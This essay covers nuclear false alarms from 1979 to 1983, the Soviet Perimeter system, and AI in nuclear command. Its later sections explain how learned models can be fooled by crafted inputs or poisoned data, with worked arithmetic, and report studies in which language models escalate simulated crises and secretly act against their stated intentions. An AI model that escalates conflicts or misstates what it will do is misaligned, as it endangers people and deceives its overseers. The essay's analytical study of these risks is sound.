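Nobody raised the alert on May 28. On June 3, within two minutes of the first false display, Strategic Air Command ordered its alert crews to board their bombers and refueling aircraft and start the engines. The president's airborne command post taxied into position for takeoff and waited, according to a White House fact sheet published by the National Security Archive.

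The Pentagon's duty officer then convened a threat assessment conference. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), explain that every command post already believed the data were false, and that the officer wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also triggered other procedures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even though NORAD had already confirmed that there was no attack. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and Strategic Air Command ended its alert a minute later.

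NORAD then put its computers back in the same configuration, hoping to reproduce the error and find its source. On June 6 the error returned. A program installed to catch it did not work, and the bomber crews started their engines again. This alert lasted 17 minutes.

One of these false alarms may have come close to reaching the president. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, later described a 3 a.m. call in which his military assistant, William Odom, told him that about 250 missiles were on their way. Odom raised the number to 2,200 in a second call. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates these calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to June 3, 1980. The 1980 date better fits the hour and the figure of 2,200, since the fault that year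 produced mostly twos and zeros. However, Brzezinski's story also includes exercise tapes, which fit 1979.

### Why NORAD did not see the error

The June 1980 fault was in a NORAD multiplexer, a small computer that turned the main computers' results into messages for the other command posts. The main computers were analyzing the sensor data correctly. NORAD sent the messages continuously to check that the lines worked. When there was no attack, they had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the numbers of missiles.

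A failing chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos, an error that requires flipping only one bit per digit. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending to everyone else. The officers responsible for assessing an attack therefore saw nothing wrong, while officers elsewhere saw false counts of hundreds or thousands of missiles.

The 46-cent chip that investigators blamed may not fully explain the false warnings. Replacing zeros with twos cannot produce the false counts of 9,000 missiles on May 28 or six on June 6. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests.

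NORAD removed missile counts from the line-check messages. It added a display of outgoing messages and an alarm that sounded when a real warning went out. It also introduced a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender calculates a short number from a message's contents and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the results differ, something has corrupted the message.

This check misses any corruption that occurs before the sender calculates the number. If a faulty device changed the missile count first, the false message would pass. NORAD therefore also added programs that tracked each message as it was prepared and compared the output with the input.

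The command centers also began keeping a telephone link open at all times so that officers could quickly identify a false display. Strategic Air Command had instructed its duty officer to alert the bomber crews at any sign of attack. Under the new rules, he normally had to first check NORAD's warning against data directly from the sensors.

### Routine alarms and the second sensor

Most false alarms were much less dramatic. Hart and Goldwater counted the missile display conferences, the lowest level of emergency call:

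| Period | Routine conferences | Conferences about a possible threat to North America |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 |
| January to June 1980 | 2,159 | 69 |

Officers evaluated a possible threat about every five days in 1979 and every two or three days in early 1980. The routine conferences all resulted from sensors detecting something real, such as a natural heat source, or from changes to the sensors themselves. NORAD officials estimated that computers and communications equipment also generated false information two or three times a year, but nobody recorded these errors before June 1980.

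Only four of the alarms in this period led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to a missile attack conference, the level that includes the president. Two of the four were the false alarms of November 1979 and June 3, 1980. Another followed real Soviet test launches in March 1980, when one missile's possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. That conference lasted five minutes, according to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980).

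The remaining false alarm, on October 3, 1979, shows the value of a second sensor. A West Coast radar mistook a falling piece of a rocket for a submarine-launched missile that would land off Oregon. NORAD kept repeating that it had high confidence in the system. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) calls it "a very chilling experience" to hear this and wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The duty officer considered raising the alert but decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

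A second radar helps if the first one is faulty, but something in the sky could cause a false alarm on both. This is why the American system uses both satellites and radar to confirm a warning.

Checking a warning against a second sensor works only if that sensor is operating. On October 28, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile was about to hit Florida. They were running a tape of a simulated launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon and confused them. Other radars that should have been covering the same area were not operating. NORAD learned that the report was false when no explosion occurred at the predicted time.

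Requiring two kinds of sensor does not protect against a fault in equipment that handles data from both. In 1980 Strategic Air Command received satellite data and some radar data directly, but it received data from the main radars for detecting land-based missiles only after NORAD had processed them.

### What a second alarm is worth

Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability given new evidence, shows why independence matters. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, and a sensor detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm once in 1,000 days.

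Over a billion days there would be 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect 990 of them. It would also give about a million false alarms. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is therefore:

990 / (990 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.1%

Now add a second sensor that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently. It would confirm about 980 of the 990 detected attacks, but only about 1,000 of the million false alarms. If both alarms sound, the chance of a real attack is:

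980 / (980 + 1,000) ≈ 50%

But if all the false alarms come from a computer that both sensors share, every false alarm will appear to come from both sensors. The chance of a real attack is then 980 / (980 + 1,000,000), or about 0.1%, which is almost the same as after one alarm.

A small shared fault does much of the same damage:

| Share of each sensor's false alarms caused by the common computer | Double false alarms in a billion days | Chance of a real attack when both alarms sound |
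|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | About 50% |
| 1% | About 11,000 | About 8% |
| 10% | About 101,000 | About 1% |
| All | 1,000,000 | About 0.1% |

A second sensor that gives no warning can be even more informative. If it is independent and working, and has had time to detect an attack, the lack of a warning lowers the chance of a real attack from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000. This is essentially how officers recognized the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

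The result also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. If a crisis raised the daily chance from one in a million to one in 1,000, a single alarm would mean about a 50% chance of a real attack. In this example, an officer who already expected war would be as worried by one alarm as a calmer officer by two. All these numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the true daily chance of an attack.

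### September 1983: one satellite and one officer

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five land-based missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide whether to believe the warning. Checks showed that the satellite was working properly, and according to *Close Calls*, the procedures called for him to report an attack.

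Petrov told his commanders it was a false alarm before he could know whether this was true. He relied partly on instinct and partly on his belief that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from the tops of clouds had caused the alarm. This could happen without any electronic component failing, so a test of the equipment would not have revealed the error.

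He could not wait for radar to settle the question. Ground radar cannot detect objects below the horizon, so it would not have picked up missiles from the United States until well into their flight.

His reasoning about the number of missiles was sound, although it depended on a guess about American plans. If only one real attack in 100 began with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms showed so few, that number would be 50 times as likely in a false alarm as in a real attack. Seeing it would reduce a 50% chance of a real attack to about 2%. The same reasoning would have been misleading in November 1979, when the false alarm showed an attack as large as a real one might be.

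The alarm came at a tense time. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month, killing almost 300 people, and documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) confirm that some senior Soviet officials feared a Western first strike that year. The public account of the alarm has much less documentary support than accounts of the American cases. It does not establish exactly how long the alarm lasted, whether Soviet forces raised their alert level, or what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

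### Good design or good luck?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980. They thought the system as a whole had worked, because people had recognized the machines' errors and prevented any irrevocable step. They considered it prudent to have started the bombers' engines, since the aircraft would have had only a few minutes to escape a real attack and could not have bombed the Soviet Union without further orders.

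Brown also emphasized these "human safeguards", but he was more worried about the equipment. He told Carter that the June failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that the situation was "very serious". He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real warning.

According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the same alarms could have been more dangerous during a crisis or at the same time as a Soviet missile test. He also thought officials were blaming cheap chips and misplaced tapes for problems in the design of the whole system. Government auditors at GAO partly supported this view, tracing the June alarms to both the faulty component and a lack of software checks on outgoing messages.

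The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 ended without a launch mainly because the warning system was well designed. Several command posts had sensor data that did not pass through the faulty equipment. Officers in different places independently noticed that this data contradicted the alarms, so avoiding a launch did not depend on one unusually calm person.

But the officers were lucky in when and how the equipment failed. In June 1980 the false numbers changed erratically and differed from one command post to another, which helped expose them. The Soviet test launches had taken place less than three months earlier. If the chip had failed during those launches, the satellites would have shown real missiles while the computers reported thousands. Officers could probably still have noticed that the numbers did not match, but they would not have had empty sensor screens to show that the warning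 was false.

Luck seems to have played a larger part in 1983, because the warning came from a single kind of sensor and one officer had to make the first judgment. Another officer might have followed the procedures, although his report alone would not have launched any missiles.

False alarms are especially dangerous if a country plans to launch on warning. In fall 1979, Odom advised the White House to cancel the option of launching Minuteman missiles while an attack was on its way, because the warning systems were "just not good enough", according to the National Security Archive (2019). The administration kept the option.

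## Systems built to launch automatically

Soviet leaders feared that an American surprise attack could kill them before they ordered a response. Launching on warning would let them respond in time, but then a false alarm could start a war. Soviet engineers developed an alternative called Perimeter, which could send launch orders to the surviving missiles after an attack had destroyed the leadership. Many people call it Dead Hand, although some researchers keep that name for a fully automatic version that they believe never went into service.

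### How Perimeter works

In peacetime, the Soviet command system was physically unable to carry out a launch order, according to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025). The leadership first had to issue a preliminary command, probably after a conference call between the general secretary, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff, the top military command. This preliminary command opened the channels for a launch order but did not launch any missiles. The leaders would then normally wait for confirmed nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before deciding whether to fire.

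The preliminary command also authorized a reserve command post to give the launch order itself, but only after confirming that nuclear explosions had occurred and that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. Accounts of the sensors differ, but together they mention instruments for detecting light, radiation, ground shocks and air pressure.

Russia's system would send the launch order by rocket, because an attack might have cut the ordinary communication lines. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, describes a radio bunker south of Moscow that would transmit to command rockets up to 600 miles away. These rockets would fly over Russia's missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting launch orders directly to the missiles, which could then fire without any action by their crews.

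On November 13, 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. Blair writes that the first was a command rocket, which relayed a launch order from space to the second, a long-range missile in Kazakhstan. This is good evidence that the relay worked, but it does not show that sensors could start the process, because the General Staff had started the exercise.

### Who makes the last decision?

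*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) says that Perimeter would pass launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. In Blair's account, a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and everything else was automatic. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet rocket forces, went further in a 1992 interview for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), saying that the sensors would trigger the command rockets and there was "no need for anyone to push a button."

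Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, contradicted him. Surikov told Hines and colleagues that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, and that their institute's director and a senior Communist Party official had approved it. He said that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected the design on the advice of Korobushin, who later described the trigger as being in service. According to Surikov, it "was never realized".

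A 1985 document supports Surikov. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who ran the party's military industry department, complained that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" was not getting enough attention (Podvig, 2006, *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*). Belyakov is unlikely to have written this if such a system had already been on duty. Podvig concludes that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the command system never operated in this mode, so someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation. It is not known how much freedom the officers at the reserve post would have had.

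Podvig's conclusion is better supported than Korobushin's claim. Blair's account is harder to dismiss, because he interviewed people who had designed and operated the system, and American officials corroborated key details. The Independent reported that other specialists thought his account unlikely but not impossible. Blair and Podvig may also disagree less than they seem to. If a launch required a team to perform mechanical steps, the team could presumably have prevented it by refusing, even if nobody had asked for their judgment.

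There is little evidence about Perimeter's current status. Mikhail Timoshenko, a retired colonel, wrote that Russia took the system off duty in June 1995. But in 2018 Viktor Yesin, who led the rocket forces' main staff from 1994 to 1996, said it was working and had been improved. Yesin was in a much better position to know. However, as *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* points out, he did not describe how Russia would activate it or whether it used sensors, so his statement does not establish how automatic it is.

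### What a fault would do

In peacetime a faulty sensor should have no effect, because nobody has issued the preliminary command. When the interviewer asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could trigger the system, he replied that it was off and that leaders would activate it only in a crisis.

How reassuring this is depends on how long a crisis lasts. Vitalii Kataev, a former party official who took part in the same interview, said his department considered the early 1980s a "pre-wartime period" and kept someone on duty every night. Neither man said that leaders activated Perimeter in those years. But suppose each day with the system on carried a one-in-a-million chance of a false launch. The risk would be one in 100,000 over ten days and about one in 550 over five years.

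With Perimeter switched on, a false warning of incoming missiles, like the one Petrov received in 1983, would not be enough to cause a launch, because the reserve post needs evidence of explosions. This is Perimeter's main safety advantage over launch on warning. A single faulty light sensor should also be harmless if the other instruments detected no explosion and the line to Moscow still worked.

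A communications fault is more troubling because the system treats silence as a sign that the leaders are dead. A broken cable would help satisfy the conditions for launch, much as it would have armed a Minuteman missile in the 1961 design. The explosion sensors would then be the only automatic barrier left. An earthquake could both shake the seismic sensors and cut the cables. It would not produce a nuclear flash or radiation, so the flash and radiation detectors should still block a launch, provided the system requires them to detect an explosion too.

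The hardest case is an accidental nuclear explosion near Moscow, which could kill the leaders, cut communications and set off every type of sensor without any fault in Perimeter itself. Podvig writes that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single explosion, presumably regarding it as an accident. A machine following a fixed rule could not make that exception unless its designers had required several explosions before a launch. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warned that a fully integrated system of this kind could turn "a single accident into nuclear holocaust."

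The officers at the reserve post would then be the last protection. They would be cut off from Moscow and might know little beyond the sensor readings. To recognize an accident, they would need an independent source of information, such as a working line to another base.

A fault could also occur after the sensors, in the equipment that sends the launch order. Blair writes that the activation message supplies part of the codes that unlock the missiles. Before activation, a short circuit at the radio station could not produce a valid order, because the station would lack that part. Afterwards the station would have the complete codes, and a fault might release them. Once the command rockets were in flight, the crews in the missile fields would presumably be unable to cancel the launch, unlike Minuteman crews, who can cancel one when only one center has voted.

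### Would automatic retaliation make leaders more patient?

The best argument for a dead hand is that leaders who are sure of retaliation can wait to find out whether a warning is real. Waiting avoids a catastrophe if the warning is false, and the system will still respond to a real attack even if they die. History News Network's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine* quotes Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel, who praised Perimeter because it could "remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military".

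A simple model shows how this could work. Let p be the chance that a warning is real, V the value a leader puts on retaliating, C the cost of starting a war by mistake, and s the chance that retaliation will still happen if the leader waits. If launching immediately makes retaliation certain, it is worthwhile for this leader only when:

p(1 − s)V > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C / [C + (1 − s)V].

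Suppose a leader considers failing to retaliate against a real attack as bad as launching on a false alarm. If waiting would make retaliation impossible, the leader would launch once the warning seemed more than 50% likely to be real. If a backup system offered a 90% chance of retaliating after waiting, the leader would hold off until the warning seemed about 91% likely to be real.

The model works only if leaders trust the backup, and testimony about whether Soviet leaders did is mixed. Podvig argues that they were under little pressure to use their missiles before losing them. One Soviet document suggests that the military expected only about 15% of its mobile launchers to survive an attack, but thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. But Surikov said that knowledgeable leaders did not believe their forces could absorb an attack and respond effectively, so they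 preferred to strike first. Korobushin said the aim was to launch as soon as satellites and radar had detected an attack, and that an order could reach every launch site in 13 seconds. If Surikov and Korobushin were right, Perimeter did little to relieve the pressure to launch early.

A dead hand might also deter an attack, since an enemy would gain less by killing the leaders, but only if the enemy knows about it. Belyakov's 1985 proposal included notifying the adversary when the system was on. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, and according to Timoshenko the United States learned of it only in 1993, so it can't have done much to deter American leaders.

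### American command rockets and proposals for a dead hand

The United States dealt with the same problem mainly by letting more people order a launch. From the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, some senior commanders had authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These conditions closely resemble Perimeter's. Soviet leaders refused to delegate this authority, and Blair argues that they automated retaliation instead. But if officers at the reserve post had the final say, Perimeter was also a form of delegation.

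The United States also had command rockets, on six Minuteman missiles in Missouri. After someone had given a valid launch order and the crew had received it, crew members would read it aloud into a device that loaded the message onto the rocket, which would then broadcast it.

By switching on Surikov's automatic trigger, leaders would have ordered retaliation in advance, on the condition that there were nuclear explosions and the leaders could not be reached. The machine would only have checked whether these conditions, chosen by people, were met. An AI system could instead classify ambiguous evidence as an attack under way, without anyone having specified how much evidence was enough.

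In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin suggested in War on the Rocks that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones leave much less time to respond to a first strike. They later repeated the proposal in a second article.

The time pressure is real, but automation relieves it safely only if the system can delay launch until nuclear explosions are detected. An American system with that requirement would keep Perimeter's main protection against false alarms, while one that launched on warning would remove the human checks that caught the errors of 1979 and 1980.

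Jessica Cox and Heather Williams support using military AI for tasks such as finding weaknesses in command systems, but they wrote in 2021 that "we cannot outsource nuclear decision-making". Other critics of automated launch point to the lack of real data on nuclear war for training an AI, and to failures of automated systems elsewhere, such as the flight-control software involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

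Another objection is that a hacker might trigger the system, or disable it just before an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which some teams could hack their opponent's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of those teams launched a nuclear attack. An enemy that thought it could switch off a dead hand might therefore be encouraged to launch the first strike that the system was meant to deter.

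### Would an automated threat be more convincing?

Perimeter and the American proposals were meant for retaliation. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) warn that a state could also use automation for aggression, by invading a neighbor and threatening a nuclear attack on anyone who intervened. Such threats are usually hard to believe, because carrying them out could be suicidal. Handing the decision to a computer could make them more believable, because fear of the consequences would no longer prevent a launch. The state would give up its ability to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

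Three survey experiments in Britain tested this idea. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. This first warning did not explicitly mention nuclear use. Participants then read that Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning. In some versions of this threat, people would still decide whether to launch, while in others an AI system would launch automatically.

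In the first experiment, in September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one of the two explicit threats. Those who read about the automated system put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack 12.3 percentage points higher than the others did, and the chance of accidental nuclear use over 13 points higher. Among them, 20% strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% of the others.

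The second experiment, with about 1,060 people, dropped a sentence stating that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. The automated threat was still more believable, but its extra effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

For the third, in October 2024, 117 members of the British Parliament read both explicit threats in random order. Their average answers were:

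| Question | Vague threat | Explicit threat, human decision | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The politicians did not find the automated threat significantly more believable or accident-prone than the human one, but they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain about a computer's behavior, or thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

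The 2026 article summarizes the experiments as showing that automation made threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. The public samples support the claim about credibility, but the parliamentary sample does not. The evidence that politicians would back down is also modest, with a difference of only 0.18 on a seven-point scale. Most of the gain in credibility came from making the nuclear threat explicit. In the first experiment, 35% of people thought a nuclear attack likely after the vague threat, compared with 56% after an explicit one.

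The scenario also made the automated threat unusually easy to believe, because participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. A real government would have trouble proving this to an enemy, who might suspect a hidden override. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that such doubts could weaken the threat.

They do not recommend building these systems, which they call "incredibly dangerous". They worry that leaders may be tempted to build them anyway, because the advantage in a crisis would come quickly while some of the drawbacks, such as a rival's military buildup, would take years to appear. They suggest international limits on automation in nuclear command. Another reason for limits is that in the game of chicken, throwing away the steering wheel works only if the other driver can still turn. If both sides automated their threats, a single false reading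 could start a war that neither government had chosen.

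## AI in nuclear command and how it can fail

Soviet engineers built Perimeter to send launch orders. The AI now being added to nuclear command has more limited uses, such as sorting satellite images, but its output can still affect whether people believe an attack is under way.

In February 2026, more than 60 people from government, industry and research met to discuss AI and nuclear risk. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), participants assumed that AI is already part of some components of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The meeting summary does not name those components. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, writes that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. Both accounts can be true, because AI can do tasks such as sorting images without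 making decisions.

### What AI does now and what it might do

This table combines the two accounts. "Planned" includes tools in development, and "proposed" means that analysts have suggested the use.

| Task | Status | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting satellite images | In use | American intelligence analysts use machine learning for the first look at images that later help planners choose targets, nuclear and otherwise |
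| Combining data from warning sensors | Planned | Developers are exploring AI that distinguishes missiles from space debris and reflected sunlight |
| Preparing information for commanders | Planned | Strategic Command told Congress in 2025 that it will use AI to speed up human decisions |
| Rerouting messages around damaged links | Proposed | The Pentagon's research agency is developing related software to defend military networks |
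| Predicting equipment failures | Proposed | The work resembles civilian uses of AI in maintenance |
| Drafting new strike plans | Proposed | Planners already use conventional modeling software, for example for bomber routes |
| Recommending options to a president | Speculative | Analysts discuss it mainly as a risk |
| Ordering a launch | Speculative | The United States and China have rejected it |

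Hays rates using AI for equipment monitoring and maintenance as low risk. Using it for message routing is medium risk, because a program that reorganizes a damaged network could accidentally cut off someone who should take part in a decision. Hays rates it as high risk to judge warnings with a model that nobody can inspect when leaders may launch on warning.

A tool can also move from one level to another. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, former Joint Staff official Austin Long describes how this might happen to the "Black Book", the president's binder of reference material. It could become a tablet, then link to databases, then predict what information the president wants, and finally recommend options. Long considers each step potentially reasonable but probably riskier than the last. Because no single step would look like handing over a decision, the federation suggests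 requiring a new review and new tests before a support tool takes on a more sensitive role.

### Why a learned model fails differently

In 1961 engineers could estimate how long noise would take to trigger the Minuteman decoder because they knew its rule, 18 correct bits in a row. A learned model instead uses weights, which are numbers adjusted during training, and often has billions of them. It multiplies its inputs by these weights and adds up the results, usually in many layers. A simple missile detector might compute a single score, s, and convert it to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s). A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of 5 gives 99.3%.

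This detector gives every input a probability of being a missile, even an input unlike any of its training examples. If no example showed sunlight reflecting off clouds as it did in September 1983, the score could still be 5. The Soviet system failed on that input without a learned model, so AI did not create this weakness. Engineers can find and correct a bad rule in a conventional program, but retraining a model on the new example may fix that case while changing its answers to others.

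A high percentage can mislead people even when the input is familiar. Suppose developers train the detector on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, and attacks are 99 times as likely as harmless events to produce a certain reading. The detector will output a 99% chance of attack for that reading. If only one in a million real events is an attack, the true chance is about 0.01%. Developers could correct for this if they knew how rare attacks were, but nobody knows the real rate.

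Language models, which generate text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, often give wrong answers without expressing doubt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture. OpenAI's models expressed doubt in 7% of their wrong answers, Google's in 14% and Anthropic's in 39%. The researchers did not measure how often the models expressed doubt when they were right, so it is unclear how reliably doubt indicates an error.

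In 8% of the wrong answers, a model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. A nuclear crisis would differ from familiar cases in many details. Language models can also invent content, and unlike a broken circuit that transmits a false number, they can add a convincing explanation. Given a report that two missile launchers have left their base, a model might write that they have moved to firing positions, because those words often appear together.

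An enemy could also create errors on purpose, by corrupting the training data or designing inputs that deceive the model. Hays warns about both. Some simple arithmetic shows why designed inputs are so effective. Suppose the detector has one layer and examines an image of 10,000 pixels, each weight has a size of 0.01, and an attacker can change each pixel's value by 0.05. By raising the pixels with positive weights and lowering the others, the attacker can make every change push the score in the same direction:

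10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5

This could raise the detector's output from 8% to 92%. Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05. A model could therefore pass extensive tests with random noise and still be easy to fool.

### When the fault is in the hardware

All of these errors can occur on computers that work correctly. But the chips that run AI can also fail, like the one NORAD blamed in 1980, and a failure can change a model's output without producing an error message.

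Many models store each weight in 16 bits. In one common format, the first bit gives the sign, the next eight set the scale, and the last seven set the precise value. The effect of a flipped bit depends on where it is. For a weight of 0.5:

| Bit that flips | New weight |
|---|---|
| Last bit | 0.504 |
| Lowest scale bit | 1 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Highest scale bit | About 1.7 × 10^38 |

The memory holds a valid number in every case, so the computer keeps running. The first three changes would usually make little difference among billions of weights, but the last could overwhelm everything else in the calculation. Flipping the highest scale bit multiplies any weight smaller than 2 by 2^128, and nearly all weights are that small. About one random flip in 16 would hit that bit.

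Such a huge error may be less dangerous than a small one, because it will often produce obvious nonsense or a number too large for the format, which software can detect. A small error in the wrong place could produce a plausible result. Suppose a weight of −0.5 in the detector's final layer multiplies an input of 6, which lowers the score by 3. If the weight's sign bit flips, the same input raises the score by 3. A total score of −3 then becomes 3, and the estimated chance of an attack rises from 5% to 95%.

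A flipped bit in a model's weights affects every later answer until someone reloads the model. A flipped bit in a temporary result affects one calculation, but if it makes a language model produce a wrong word, that word becomes part of the input for the next one. A faulty processor can multiply incorrectly, perhaps only for certain numbers or at certain temperatures, which makes the fault hard to reproduce.

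Error-correcting memory protects stored data with extra check bits, typically eight for every 64. Each check bit records whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. A single flipped bit causes a unique combination of these checks to fail, so the memory can locate the bit and flip it back. The usual design corrects one flip and detects two, but it can miss three or more.

A model with eight billion 16-bit weights fills two billion 64-bit blocks of memory. If each block had a one-in-a-billion chance of a bit flip each day, the model would suffer about two flips a day. Error-correcting memory would correct almost all of them, since the chance of two independent flips in the same block that day, anywhere in the model, would be about one in a billion. These rates are illustrative, and one failing memory chip could damage several bits of a block at once.

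Error-correcting memory cannot catch a bad multiplication, because it would calculate correct check bits for the wrong result. NORAD's message checks had the same weakness. Engineers can guard against such errors by running the calculation on two machines and comparing the results, or on three and taking the majority result. Running it twice on one machine would catch a momentary fault, but a permanent fault might produce the same wrong result both times.

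Comparing the outputs of two machines is harder with language models because developers usually run them with some randomness, so two healthy machines can give different answers. Engineers would first have to make both machines use the same random choices. Even then, the comparison only protects against hardware faults, because machines running the same model will all make the mistakes it has learned.

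AI could also make a fault in another system harder to notice. If a language model had summarized the erratic missile counts of June 1980, it might have described a large submarine attack without mentioning that the counts were erratic. Officers would need to see the raw numbers as well as the summary.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate simulated conflicts. The same year Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models were more aggressive. Those models are now obsolete, but researchers have since repeated the exercise with newer ones.

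Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

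At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning smaller weapons for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side reached the level of threatening strategic strikes, which would hit the enemy's homeland. The models differed:

| Model | Reached tactical use | Reached strategic threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
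| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

Payne also built accidents into the game. A nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that suffered the accident knew it was unintended. Two of the three all-out wars resulted from such accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a large nuclear campaign in one game and a final warning in the other, and the accident rule escalated both choices to all-out war.

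The 95% figure is weaker evidence about real crises than it seems. The side that escalated more gained territory, and a side won outright by gaining enough of it, so nuclear weapons were a good way to win. The count also appears to include any action above the tactical level, some of which were threats. There were only 21 games and no human players for comparison. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from those without, so the deadline may not explain all of GPT-5.2's change.

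A much larger test produced far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to choose a course of action in 151 expert-written scenarios. The test varied the country and the wording and asked each version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. They chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

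Part of the gap comes from the number of decisions. An average game in Payne's tournament lasted almost 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, 47% of games would include it (1 − 0.98^31). So a model that rarely recommends nuclear use can still be dangerous if someone consults it often enough during a crisis. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's scoring and from each side reacting to the other's escalation.

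The most worrying result from Jensen and colleagues may be that models answered the same question inconsistently. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers shuffled the order of the options and allowed the usual randomness in the models' answers, but neither should change advice about nuclear war. But the most consistent model on escalation, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also chose nuclear use most often.

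The language of the prompt can matter too. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to choose the last move of a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons and launching them guaranteed victory. When its side was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of 30 runs in English and in none of 30 in Japanese. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to do all its reasoning in English raised the rate to 93%, while an instruction to reason in Japanese gave 37%.

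Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of the language. This is less alarming than it sounds, because launching always won the game and nobody could retaliate. But the instruction about language changed Claude's decision even though it gave Claude no new information about the crisis. Before using such a model as an adviser, a government would have to test the exact prompts, settings and documents it planned to use, and retest them after every change.

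### How reliable would it need to be?

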